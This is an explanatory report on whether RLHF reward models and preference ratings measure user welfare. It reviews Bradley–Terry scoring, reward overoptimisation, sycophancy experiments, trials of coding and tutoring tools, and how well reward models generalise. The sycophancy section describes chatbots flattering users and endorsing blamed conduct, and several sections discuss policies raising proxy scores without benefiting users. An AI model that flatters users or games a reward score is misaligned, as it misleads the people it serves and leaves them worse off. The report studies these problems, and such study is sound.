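# Do learned reward and preference scores track user welfare when AI outputs change?

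## What do reward and preference scores measure, and what is user welfare?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. AI developers fit it to records of people choosing between answers, then use it to train language models to give higher-scoring answers and to compare finished models. Win rates and leaderboard ratings come from the same kind of data, and this report calls all of these numbers *preference scores*. None of them comes from observing what happens to the people who use the answers. A higher score may still mean that users are better off, but that needs evidence, which is harder to get when the answers being scored differ from the ones people originally compared.

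### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes what became the standard version, used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labelers to write good answers to a set of prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. For a further set of roughly 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine model answers at a time. Each ranking gives a set of pairwise comparisons, 36 for a ranking of nine answers. A reward model with six billion parameters learned to predict which answer in each pair the labelers had ranked higher. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

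A single comparison carries very little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The second answer, which won, was more up to date, longer and more cautious, but the label does not record which of these differences decided the vote.

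In this setting a language model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. The learned score is a *proxy reward*: training raises it in place of the true objective, which nobody can measure directly. Because the proxy is imperfect, developers add a penalty for straying. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

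where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference policy, normally the supervised model from which training started. The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. For one prompt it is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over the answers that the trained policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy favours answers that the reference rarely produced.

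Researchers often use this divergence to report *optimisation pressure*, or how strongly training or selection favours high scores. It also applies without training, as in best-of-$n$ sampling, where a developer draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the divergence for best-of-$n$ as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

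Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Their method still has an implicit reward score, which is $\lambda$ times the log ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy, so it relies on the same assumptions as training a separate reward model.

Leaderboards apply the same statistics to finished models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two models, and the fitted score rates a whole model rather than a single answer. Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that the company behind the site, now called Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling comparison tests to businesses.

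### What comparisons identify

Fitting a score requires a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(a) - r(b)))}$$

If answer $a$ scores 2 and answer $b$ scores 1, the model predicts that a rater picks $a$ about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives even odds. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it can also be calculated from how often raters prefer one answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.85/0.15)$, or about 1.7.

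The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + f(x)$, where $f$ is any function of the prompt, shifts both scores equally and so leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the shift also leaves the optimal policy under the KL penalty unchanged. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and the arbitrary offset can differ for every prompt. Teams choose a zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero, while Gao and colleagues did the same for the initial policy's answers.

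In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand. An operator has an engine with low or high mileage and can keep or replace it. The mileage stands for the prompt, and the two actions stand for the answers.

| Mileage and action | Original reward | Reward recovered from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
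| Low, replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High, keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High, replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Both columns have a gap of 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage, so they predict the same choices. But keeping a low-mileage engine is better than keeping a high-mileage one in the original column, and slightly worse in the recovered column. Comparisons within each state cannot show which column is right.

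When two models answer the same prompts, $f(x)$ enters both average scores and cancels in the difference. If the newer model also attracts different prompts, the difference between the averages contains an arbitrary term, which could be positive or negative. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that, for a fixed set of items, Bradley–Terry scores are determined up to one additive constant if the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of recorded wins leads from any item to any other. When raters compare answers only within separate domains, no such chain links the domains, so scores from different domains can't be meaningfully compared, even though a reward model will still produce them.

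The unit of the score also depends on how consistent the raters are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, include an explicit noise scale in the model, which divides the quality gap before it enters the formula. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 2. With a noise scale of 1, raters choose the better answer 88% of the time; with a scale of 4, they do so 62% of the time. Fitting the formula without the noise scale gives a gap of 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, although the answers are the same and only the raters' consistency has changed. Rescaling the scores to a common variance, as Gao and colleagues did, makes numbers within a study comparable but does not turn them into units of benefit.

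A large gap therefore means that people choose reliably, not that the choice is important. If two answers differ only in a glaring spelling mistake, nearly every rater picks the one without it, and at 98% agreement the gap is about 4. But when the answers give different doses of a drug and few raters can tell which dose is safe, the raters split almost evenly and the gap is close to zero.

Training can then amplify a small difference in scores. The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescales. Suppose two answers' scores differ by 0.1, so raters split 52.5 to 47.5 between them. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and $\lambda = 0.02$, the optimal policy gives the slightly favoured one 99.3% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that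 a seemingly minor error in the reward model can therefore become a large one in the policy.

### Accounts of welfare

User welfare is how well off an answer leaves the person who uses it. People have long disagreed about what being well off means, and three accounts matter here because each requires different evidence.

On the preference account, people are well off to the extent that they get what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. On the experience account, their welfare depends on how their lives feel to them. Lambert traces the wish to put all such feelings on one scale to Jeremy Bentham's hedonic calculus in the early nineteenth century. A third approach measures outcomes that most people have reason to value, such as learning, health or money.

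A student who asks a chatbot for help with a homework problem shows how they come apart. A full solution is pleasant to receive and would probably win a side-by-side comparison with a hint. The student may feel relieved that evening. Three weeks later the hint might have produced the better exam mark, and a student who had known this in advance might have asked for the hint. (Or might not: some people want the evening off, and on the preference account that is a perfectly good answer.)

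Comparison data are closest to the preference account, but they record which of two answers a person picked given what they knew at the time. To get closer to *informed* preferences, a study has to let raters check the facts or ask users again after they have acted on the advice. Measuring experienced wellbeing requires a comparison group and questions about mood or satisfaction, preferably repeated over days or weeks. Outcome studies use measures such as test results, diagnoses or bank balances, and they work best when researchers randomly assign people to different systems. These studies can detect harm that users never noticed, but researchers have to decide which outcomes count, and users may disagree with their choice. For example, a student might value a free evening more than higher exam marks. Researchers have to test whether ratings agree with these other measures, because agreement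 does not follow from the Bradley–Terry formula.

### When a fitted reward is a welfare measure

The Bradley–Terry model is the binary logit, which economists have long fitted to people's choices between two options and used to draw conclusions about welfare. Rawat argues, however, that preference optimisation "is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation". This means the analyst must be able to say what the reward stands for in the chooser's situation, which takes assumptions that the comparisons do not supply.

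The most basic of these assumptions is that choices reveal what is good for the chooser. Someone who buys a train ticket pays for it and takes the journey, whereas a paid labeler who clicks on an answer neither pays for it nor uses it. An economist can also use the ticket's price to convert the estimated utility into money, but a click has no price. The assumption has critics even when people choose for themselves. Lambert cites Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman, who pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker who wishes they didn't want to smoke.

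Training maximises the *expected* score, so for a given prompt, a policy that scores 4 half the time and 0 otherwise counts as exactly as good as one that always scores 2. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such averaging is legitimate only if a person's preferences among gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of any parts the gambles share. Their utility scale comes from choices among gambles, whereas the Bradley–Terry scale comes from how consistently people choose between guaranteed outcomes, so the two may differ. Lambert claims that essentially none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can be circular. He offers this as a judgement, without figures for how often each condition fails, but even occasional failures would undermine reading the average score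 as average benefit.

Adding together the utilities of several users also requires a justification, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a theorem by John Harsanyi that has its own conditions. The goal also has to be stable. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a theorem that RLHF raises welfare if the objective at deployment is stable and aligned with the reward. If users turn out to weigh their goals differently, a policy trained on one fixed weighting has already concentrated on answers that suit that weighting. The theorem is a useful positive result, but it assumes that reward is aligned with welfare, which is still in doubt.

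### Where score and welfare can part

Three separate gaps lie between a high score and a better-off user, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

One gap is between a rater's judgement and the user's welfare. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labelers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the people who wrote them intended. The team also had labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They stopped asking labelers whether an output was potentially harmful because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the output, yet welfare depends mostly on that use. When users rate answers themselves, as on Chatbot Arena, they don't have to guess anyone's intentions, but they still vote before finding out whether the advice was any good.

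A learned score can also differ from the rater's judgement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training set with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers outside it with 69.6%. These averages don't show whether the models had learned all they could, because the highest possible accuracy depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If labelers choose independently and split 84 to 16 on every pair, they agree about 73% of the time, and a perfect predictor, which always names the majority's choice, is right 84% of the time. If they are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect predictor is right only about 73% of the time. The 72.4% accuracy could therefore be the highest possible or about 11 points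 below it.

The remaining gap is between the outputs used to fit a score and the outputs it is used to judge. Any difference between the two, in prompts or in answers, is a *distribution shift*. Halpern and colleagues describe the same problem as generalising to new answers, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. RLHF shifts the answers by design. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons involved answers from the supervised models, and the reward model then scored answers from a policy that was moving away from those models. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty limits this movement, which keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. Nothing similar keeps a new model from another developer near those answers.

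Studying this last gap would ideally involve collecting fresh human judgements at every stage of training, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used the six-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model in place of human labelers. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, fitted smaller reward models to those labels, and measured how the large model's score changed as they optimised against the small ones. The large model's score is the *gold reward*, a stronger evaluator's score used as a substitute for true quality. Aouad and colleagues also use the term for an ideal, unobserved reward that encodes human preferences, which they replace with a 70-billion-parameter model in their experiments. Such experiments can show how a proxy diverges from its evaluator with a precision that human studies rarely reach. But the InstructGPT gold model is itself fitted to labelers' choices, so a policy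 could raise the gold reward throughout training and leave users no better off.

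## Do people's ratings of AI answers show what is good for them?

A gold model fitted to labelers' choices can stand in for user welfare only if people approve of the answers that do them good. Researchers can test this without a reward model by randomly assigning people different kinds of AI help, asking what they think of it, and separately measuring their outcomes. Several studies come close to this design, covering advice about quarrels, programming, school mathematics and daily conversation. People's approval matches their outcomes in some studies but not in others. Whether it does depends heavily on when people judge the help and what they could have known by then.

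### Flattering advice

AI answers are *sycophantic* when they agree with or flatter users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on such answers with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on who was in the wrong. The team chose four quarrels in which the voters had blamed the writer and OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. They randomly assigned each participant to read either a reply that took the writer's side or one that agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, participants discussed a past conflict of their own over eight turns with a chatbot instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their actions.

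The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales. Willingness to repair combines apologising, making amends and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the reply | Belief in having been right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
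| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In all three experiments, people rated replies higher when those replies left them surer of themselves and less inclined to put things right. They also trusted the source of those replies more and said they were more likely to return to it. Cheng and colleagues looked at behaviour as well as stated intentions, using the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. In these letters, 75% of people who had received the critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic ones.

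A rough calculation suggests that this preference would be modest in comparison data, though training under a weak KL penalty can amplify a much smaller one. The 95% confidence interval for the quality effect in the live chat runs from 0.27 to 0.66, which implies that individual marks had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the marks are roughly normal, a random participant from the sycophantic group gave a higher mark than a random participant from the other group about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.37. People who saw both replies side by side might choose differently.

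In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI had written all the replies. Participants who believed a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher. But the researchers detected no difference in how much the reply changed participants' belief that they had been right or their willingness to repair the relationship. Naming a different author can therefore raise an answer's rating without detectably changing how the answer affects people.

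It is harder to say how bad the sycophantic replies were for the participants themselves. Apart from the letters, the outcome is an intention people stated a few minutes after reading, and nobody checked whether any friendship recovered. An apology also benefits the person who receives it, perhaps more than the person who makes it. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral reply, because the team found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

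A further problem with the live chat is that the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever the user's story, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The team had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of those participants had presumably behaved well, and a chatbot that talked them into apologising did not help them. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because voters had already blamed the writer. They are good evidence that approval fails to identify bad advice when outsiders think the user is wrong. There is weaker evidence that higher approval goes with lower welfare in personal advice generally.

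None of the three experiments trained a model on the ratings. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response to the research, also published in *Science*, calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences, but notes that questions of method and interpretation remain. The behaviour of commercial models fits that explanation. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 of them with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When forum voters had blamed the writer of a post, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. These results show that sycophancy is common, but not that training on ratings caused it.

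In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users publicly objected to its flattery. But the version that Cheng and colleagues tested, from November 2024, already defended people whom the voters blamed. Participants in the experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as fair, objective or honest, about as often as other participants described the critical one that way. Public complaints may lead companies to correct obvious flattery, but these participants mostly did not notice the flattery they received.

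### Help that people have used for months

The people in those experiments rated the answers straight away. A trial of programming tools suggests that even later ratings, given after users have experienced the results, may not show what is good for them.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do anyway, which typically took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

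Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase in time.

The size of the error is surprising because people experience time directly, but no developer did the same task both with and without AI, so none of them could compare the two times. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) raises the same difficulty for apps that suggest places to go, because nobody observes what the user's day would have been like without the suggestion. Becker and colleagues also found that developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, both with AI and without. The developers could tell roughly which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged the difference AI made. Judging whether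 an answer left someone better off also requires estimating a difference, between how things went with the answer and how they would have gone without it.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Some reported that this took less effort. If so, their approval of AI could have been right about their welfare even though they were wrong about how long the work took. Becker and colleagues list this trade of speed for ease among the explanations for which their evidence is unclear. It would help explain why developers kept using Cursor, but not why they said it saved time when they were asked specifically about time.

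The open-source trial was small, its developers knew their projects unusually well, and the tools date from early 2025. Results differed elsewhere. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned AI features to 96 Google engineers for a complex work task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide interval. A Google engineer who believed AI saved 20% would have been about right, but the same belief was badly wrong in the open-source trial, so an outsider could not tell from the belief alone whether it was accurate.

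People's approval of AI can make its effects harder to measure, as a larger follow-up shows. METR, the research organisation behind the 2025 trial, ran a second one from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates of the speedup unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

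Turning down paid work rather than doing it without AI is a much stronger sign of approval than clicking on a preferred answer, because it means giving up income. That approval may well be justified. But the trial can't show whether it is, because it loses the people and tasks whose results with and without AI would have to be compared.

Some evidence also suggests that developers can predict which tasks AI will speed up more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the follow-up data and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI, against 6% across the whole sample. The data have the selection problems that METR describes, so this evidence is weak. If the result holds up, people may be able to tell where AI helps more even when they misjudge how much it helps, and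 ranking models requires only getting the order right.

### Effects that arrive after the rating

Some harms can't appear in a rating because they have not happened yet. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a Turkish high school that closely resembles the homework example in the previous section. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the researchers ran four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

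One group of pupils practised with their textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers. AI improved performance during practice, but when the researchers took it away, pupils who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the loss.

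Pupils who used GPT Base did better in practice than those who used the textbook, but worse on the later test, which they took without the chatbot. A pupil who rated the chatbot straight after practising could have judged it only on the practice problems. Its answers did help with those, so a pupil would not have had to be foolish or easily flattered to rate it well. Collecting more ratings at that point would not have revealed the harm.

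Both chatbots used GPT-4, so the loss came from the kind of answers the pupils received, not from AI help as such. A developer choosing between the two designs would need to know how pupils did on their own afterwards.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to conversations about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the participant liked. Questionnaires then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

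In this trial, signs of approval were correlated with worse outcomes. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it at the end, and those who saw it as a friend spent less time with other people. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more, and dependence may have increased trust rather than the other way round. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one made people lonelier on average.

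The randomized part of the trial suggests the opposite. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot most, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text users. After adjustment for time spent, they also ended the four weeks slightly less lonely (a regression coefficient of −0.03 on a four-point scale) and less dependent (−0.11 on a five-point scale) than text users. If time spent is a rough sign of liking, people in this case liked the version that was better for them.

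The case is weak, though, because the differences are tiny and shrank or disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. The analysis also holds time constant even though the kind of chatbot influenced how long people talked, so it no longer compares the groups exactly as random assignment created them. A product team would also want to know the total effect of switching to the engaging voice, but the adjusted figures leave out the effect of the extra minutes.

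### One impression behind several ratings

If a single rating hides too much, researchers could ask raters to score several qualities separately and give more weight to the ones that matter for welfare. This works only if raters can judge each quality independently. When they can't, a good general impression raises their scores for every quality, which psychologists call the *halo effect*.

In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) looked for such a pattern in ratings of current AI text. He asked 117 Americans who had used AI before to read unlabelled answers from Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4.1, Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.1. Each model explained opportunity cost to a beginner, drafted an email to a manager and helped to choose between two holidays. Participants rated every answer from 1 to 7 for clarity, tone, prose quality, conciseness and originality.

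Karim then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the five marks that accounts for the most variation in them. This sum accounted for 63.2% of the variation, which would imply a correlation of about 0.54 between each pair of qualities if all pairs were equally correlated. Clarity had a weight of 0.449 and prose quality 0.476, both close to the 0.447 that each quality would have if all five were weighted equally. The two qualities therefore contributed almost equally to one overall impression. Karim concludes that users see quality as a single thing and do not separate how well a text reads from how well it works.

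That conclusion goes further than the data. A common component would also appear if some participants marked generously and others harshly, or if the clearer answers really were better written, which would not be very surprising since clarity is part of good prose. More importantly, none of the five marks concerns whether an answer was true or helped anyone do anything, so the study does not show that people mistake elegance for accuracy. It does give a reason to expect that extra rating questions will add less new information than their number suggests.

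Karim also tested whether ratings predict what people would pay. After choosing a model, participants could bid up to $15 for access to it, under rules that made an honest bid the best strategy. A rating one point higher for prose quality and originality was associated with a bid 52 cents higher, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 65 cents and a 95% interval from roughly −$0.76 to $1.79 per point. The upper end is more than a quarter of the average bid of $6.70. The bids were also hypothetical, because Karim never carried out the purchases. The test therefore leaves open whether people value the answers they rate highly.

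### Whether outside observers judge better

Outside experts can also misjudge what helps users. In the programming trial, Becker and colleagues described their design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning researchers and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and the machine-learning researchers predicted 38%, while the developers themselves had predicted 24%. AI actually increased the time, so the experts were further off than the developers. The experts had worked from a description, though, and might have done better after watching the recordings.

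The chatbot trial provides a less direct example. Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify the chatbot's messages. It detected empathy in 47% of messages in the text version, 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral voice. It also classified 3% of messages in the text version as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 14% with the engaging voice. Someone judging by these features would have ranked text first. But at average levels of use, text users ended up lonelier and more dependent than users of either voice. Fang and colleagues suggest that supportive language may itself encourage reliance. The differences in outcome are too small to prove this, but they don't support the idea that one can judge users' welfare from a transcript.

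Observers have an advantage over users in judging answers about the user's own conduct. The user would like to be told they were right, but a Reddit voter gains nothing by saying so. Cheng and colleagues rely on this when they use Reddit votes as their standard. They caution that the voters' norms are those of one online community. The voters had also heard only one side of the story.

Users know things that observers have to guess, especially what they want the answer for. Someone who asks for a full solution to a mathematics problem may be revising for an exam, or may need to work out how many floor tiles to buy before the shop closes. A hint would be better for the student but useless to the shopper, and an observer who sees only the prompt, as InstructGPT's labelers did, can't tell which person is asking. This is a serious problem on the preference account of welfare, because the observer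 may replace the user's goal with one that seems more respectable.

Users' ratings should be most reliable when users have already received the benefit and can easily picture the alternative. A joke that makes someone laugh has already done most of its good. Someone who asks for a less formal email can see at once whether the new draft is less formal. On the experience account, even the pleasure of a flattering reply is a benefit, though it has to be weighed against any later harm from the quarrel. The trials give little evidence of how much ordinary use is like this, because the researchers chose cases where they expected problems. Cheng and colleagues chose quarrels on which GPT-4o and the voters disagreed, and Bastani and colleagues tested pupils on skills they were supposed to be learning. A random sample of everyday requests might show much closer agreement between ratings and outcomes,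 but a developer cannot assume this for advice, teaching or long projects.

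## How reliable are the scores on unfamiliar requests and answers?

Ratings can miss what is good for users even when people rate the exact answers being scored. A reward model can add errors because developers mostly apply it to prompts and answers that no rater has seen. These errors can occur even if nobody trains a model against the score, for instance when users ask about new subjects, a new model writes in a different style, or the people whose preferences matter are not the ones who supplied the data.

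### Accuracy and calibration

A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the rater chose the higher-scoring answer. Its *calibration* is how well the gap between the two scores predicts the chance of that choice. If a gap implies an 80% chance, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs with that gap. A model can rank most pairs correctly and still be badly calibrated because its gaps are too large. Training then favours the higher-scoring answer more strongly than the raters' choices justify.

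Researchers usually report *expected calibration error*. They group predictions by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured both quantities for an early open reward model, using human comparisons of summaries. They then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

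| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. Some of that loss may have occurred because translation blurred differences that the original raters noticed. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence fell only from about 87% on the English pairs to 86% on the pairs with translated answers, while accuracy fell by almost seven points.

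The same thing happened when the team randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words in the answers. When they changed only a few words, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. The gaps were therefore most misleading for answers that were only somewhat unfamiliar, which are probably more common in practice.

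LeVine and colleagues also tried to flag unfamiliar pairs using only the two scores. Their measure rated a pair with translated answers as more unusual than an ordinary pair 73% of the time, and a pair with a translated prompt 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure depends on the absolute level of the scores, which Bradley–Terry training leaves arbitrary, so it may not work for other reward models.

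### New answers, new raters, and everything at once

An experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of new answers more cleanly by keeping the prompts and the rater the same. The rater was ArmoRM, an existing reward model that the team treated as the ground truth. They trained a new reward model on ArmoRM's choices between answers in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The new model agreed with ArmoRM on 76.2% of UltraFeedback answer pairs, but on only 58.7% of pairs written by Pythia-2.8B, a small language model.

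Unfamiliarity explains only part of that 17.5-point drop. A reward model trained on Pythia's own answers reached 66.0% on them, probably because two answers from one small model are often about equally good. Training on Pythia's answers therefore recovered about 7 points, and the other 10 seem to come from harder comparisons.

The InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of new labelers about 3 percentage points less accurately than those of the labelers whose ratings they were trained on. This gives a rough idea of how much accuracy drops with new raters, but OpenAI had recruited both groups for similar work, and the public may differ from either group by more than the groups differ from each other.

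In practice, prompts, answers and raters usually change together. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. In their three helpfulness datasets, preferred answers average 56 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Anthropic Helpful, 389 for HelpSteer3 and 275 for UltraFeedback. Human raters supplied the preferences for Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 supplied them for UltraFeedback. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the original labels.

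| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3% on data like its training data but 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached 72.6% on that same test, so about 7 points of the drop come from a harder test and about 12 from failure to transfer. Across both model families and all the datasets, the average transfer loss was 5.2 points. For helpfulness alone it was about 8.4 points, which implies a loss of only about 2 points for the three harmlessness datasets. That loss may be smaller because raters agree more about harm than about help, or because the three datasets resemble each other more, since their preferred answers are all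 fairly short.

Le and colleagues mainly studied how to train a strong reward model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems they can't fully judge. Using weak labels in the simplest way added an average of 1.15 points to the transfer loss, so most of the loss would remain with perfect labels. They warn that a strong model's improvement over its weak teacher on familiar data can hide failure elsewhere. This happened only in some cases. In the Llama helpfulness tests, the improvement was larger on the unfamiliar dataset in four of six cases.

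Users may also want different answers to the same question. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built 1,097 test cases around this problem. For each task, language models wrote four answers that varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a request to suit each answer. For the task of defining armed robbery, one request was for a precise legal definition and another was for an explanation to give teenagers at a community safety workshop. A good reward model should rank the four answers differently for each request.

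The best of 24 reward models ranked the intended answer above a given rival 70% of the time and above all three rivals 49% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. Two language models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which have only an implicit score, reached about 55% and 30% on the same measures. The intended answer may be disputable in some of these errors, because language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and no real user chose between them. But the requests stated the preference explicitly, and the task is harder when users leave it unstated, as they often do.

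### Comparing answers to different prompts

All these accuracy figures come from comparing answers to the same prompt. Developers also compare answers to different prompts, for instance when they score a large pool of answers and keep the top 30% as training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well reward models make such comparisons.

Their main test used 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four answers that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A reward model scored all 1,512 answers. The researchers kept the 454 highest-scoring answers across all prompts and averaged their human ratings. They measured accuracy within each prompt separately.

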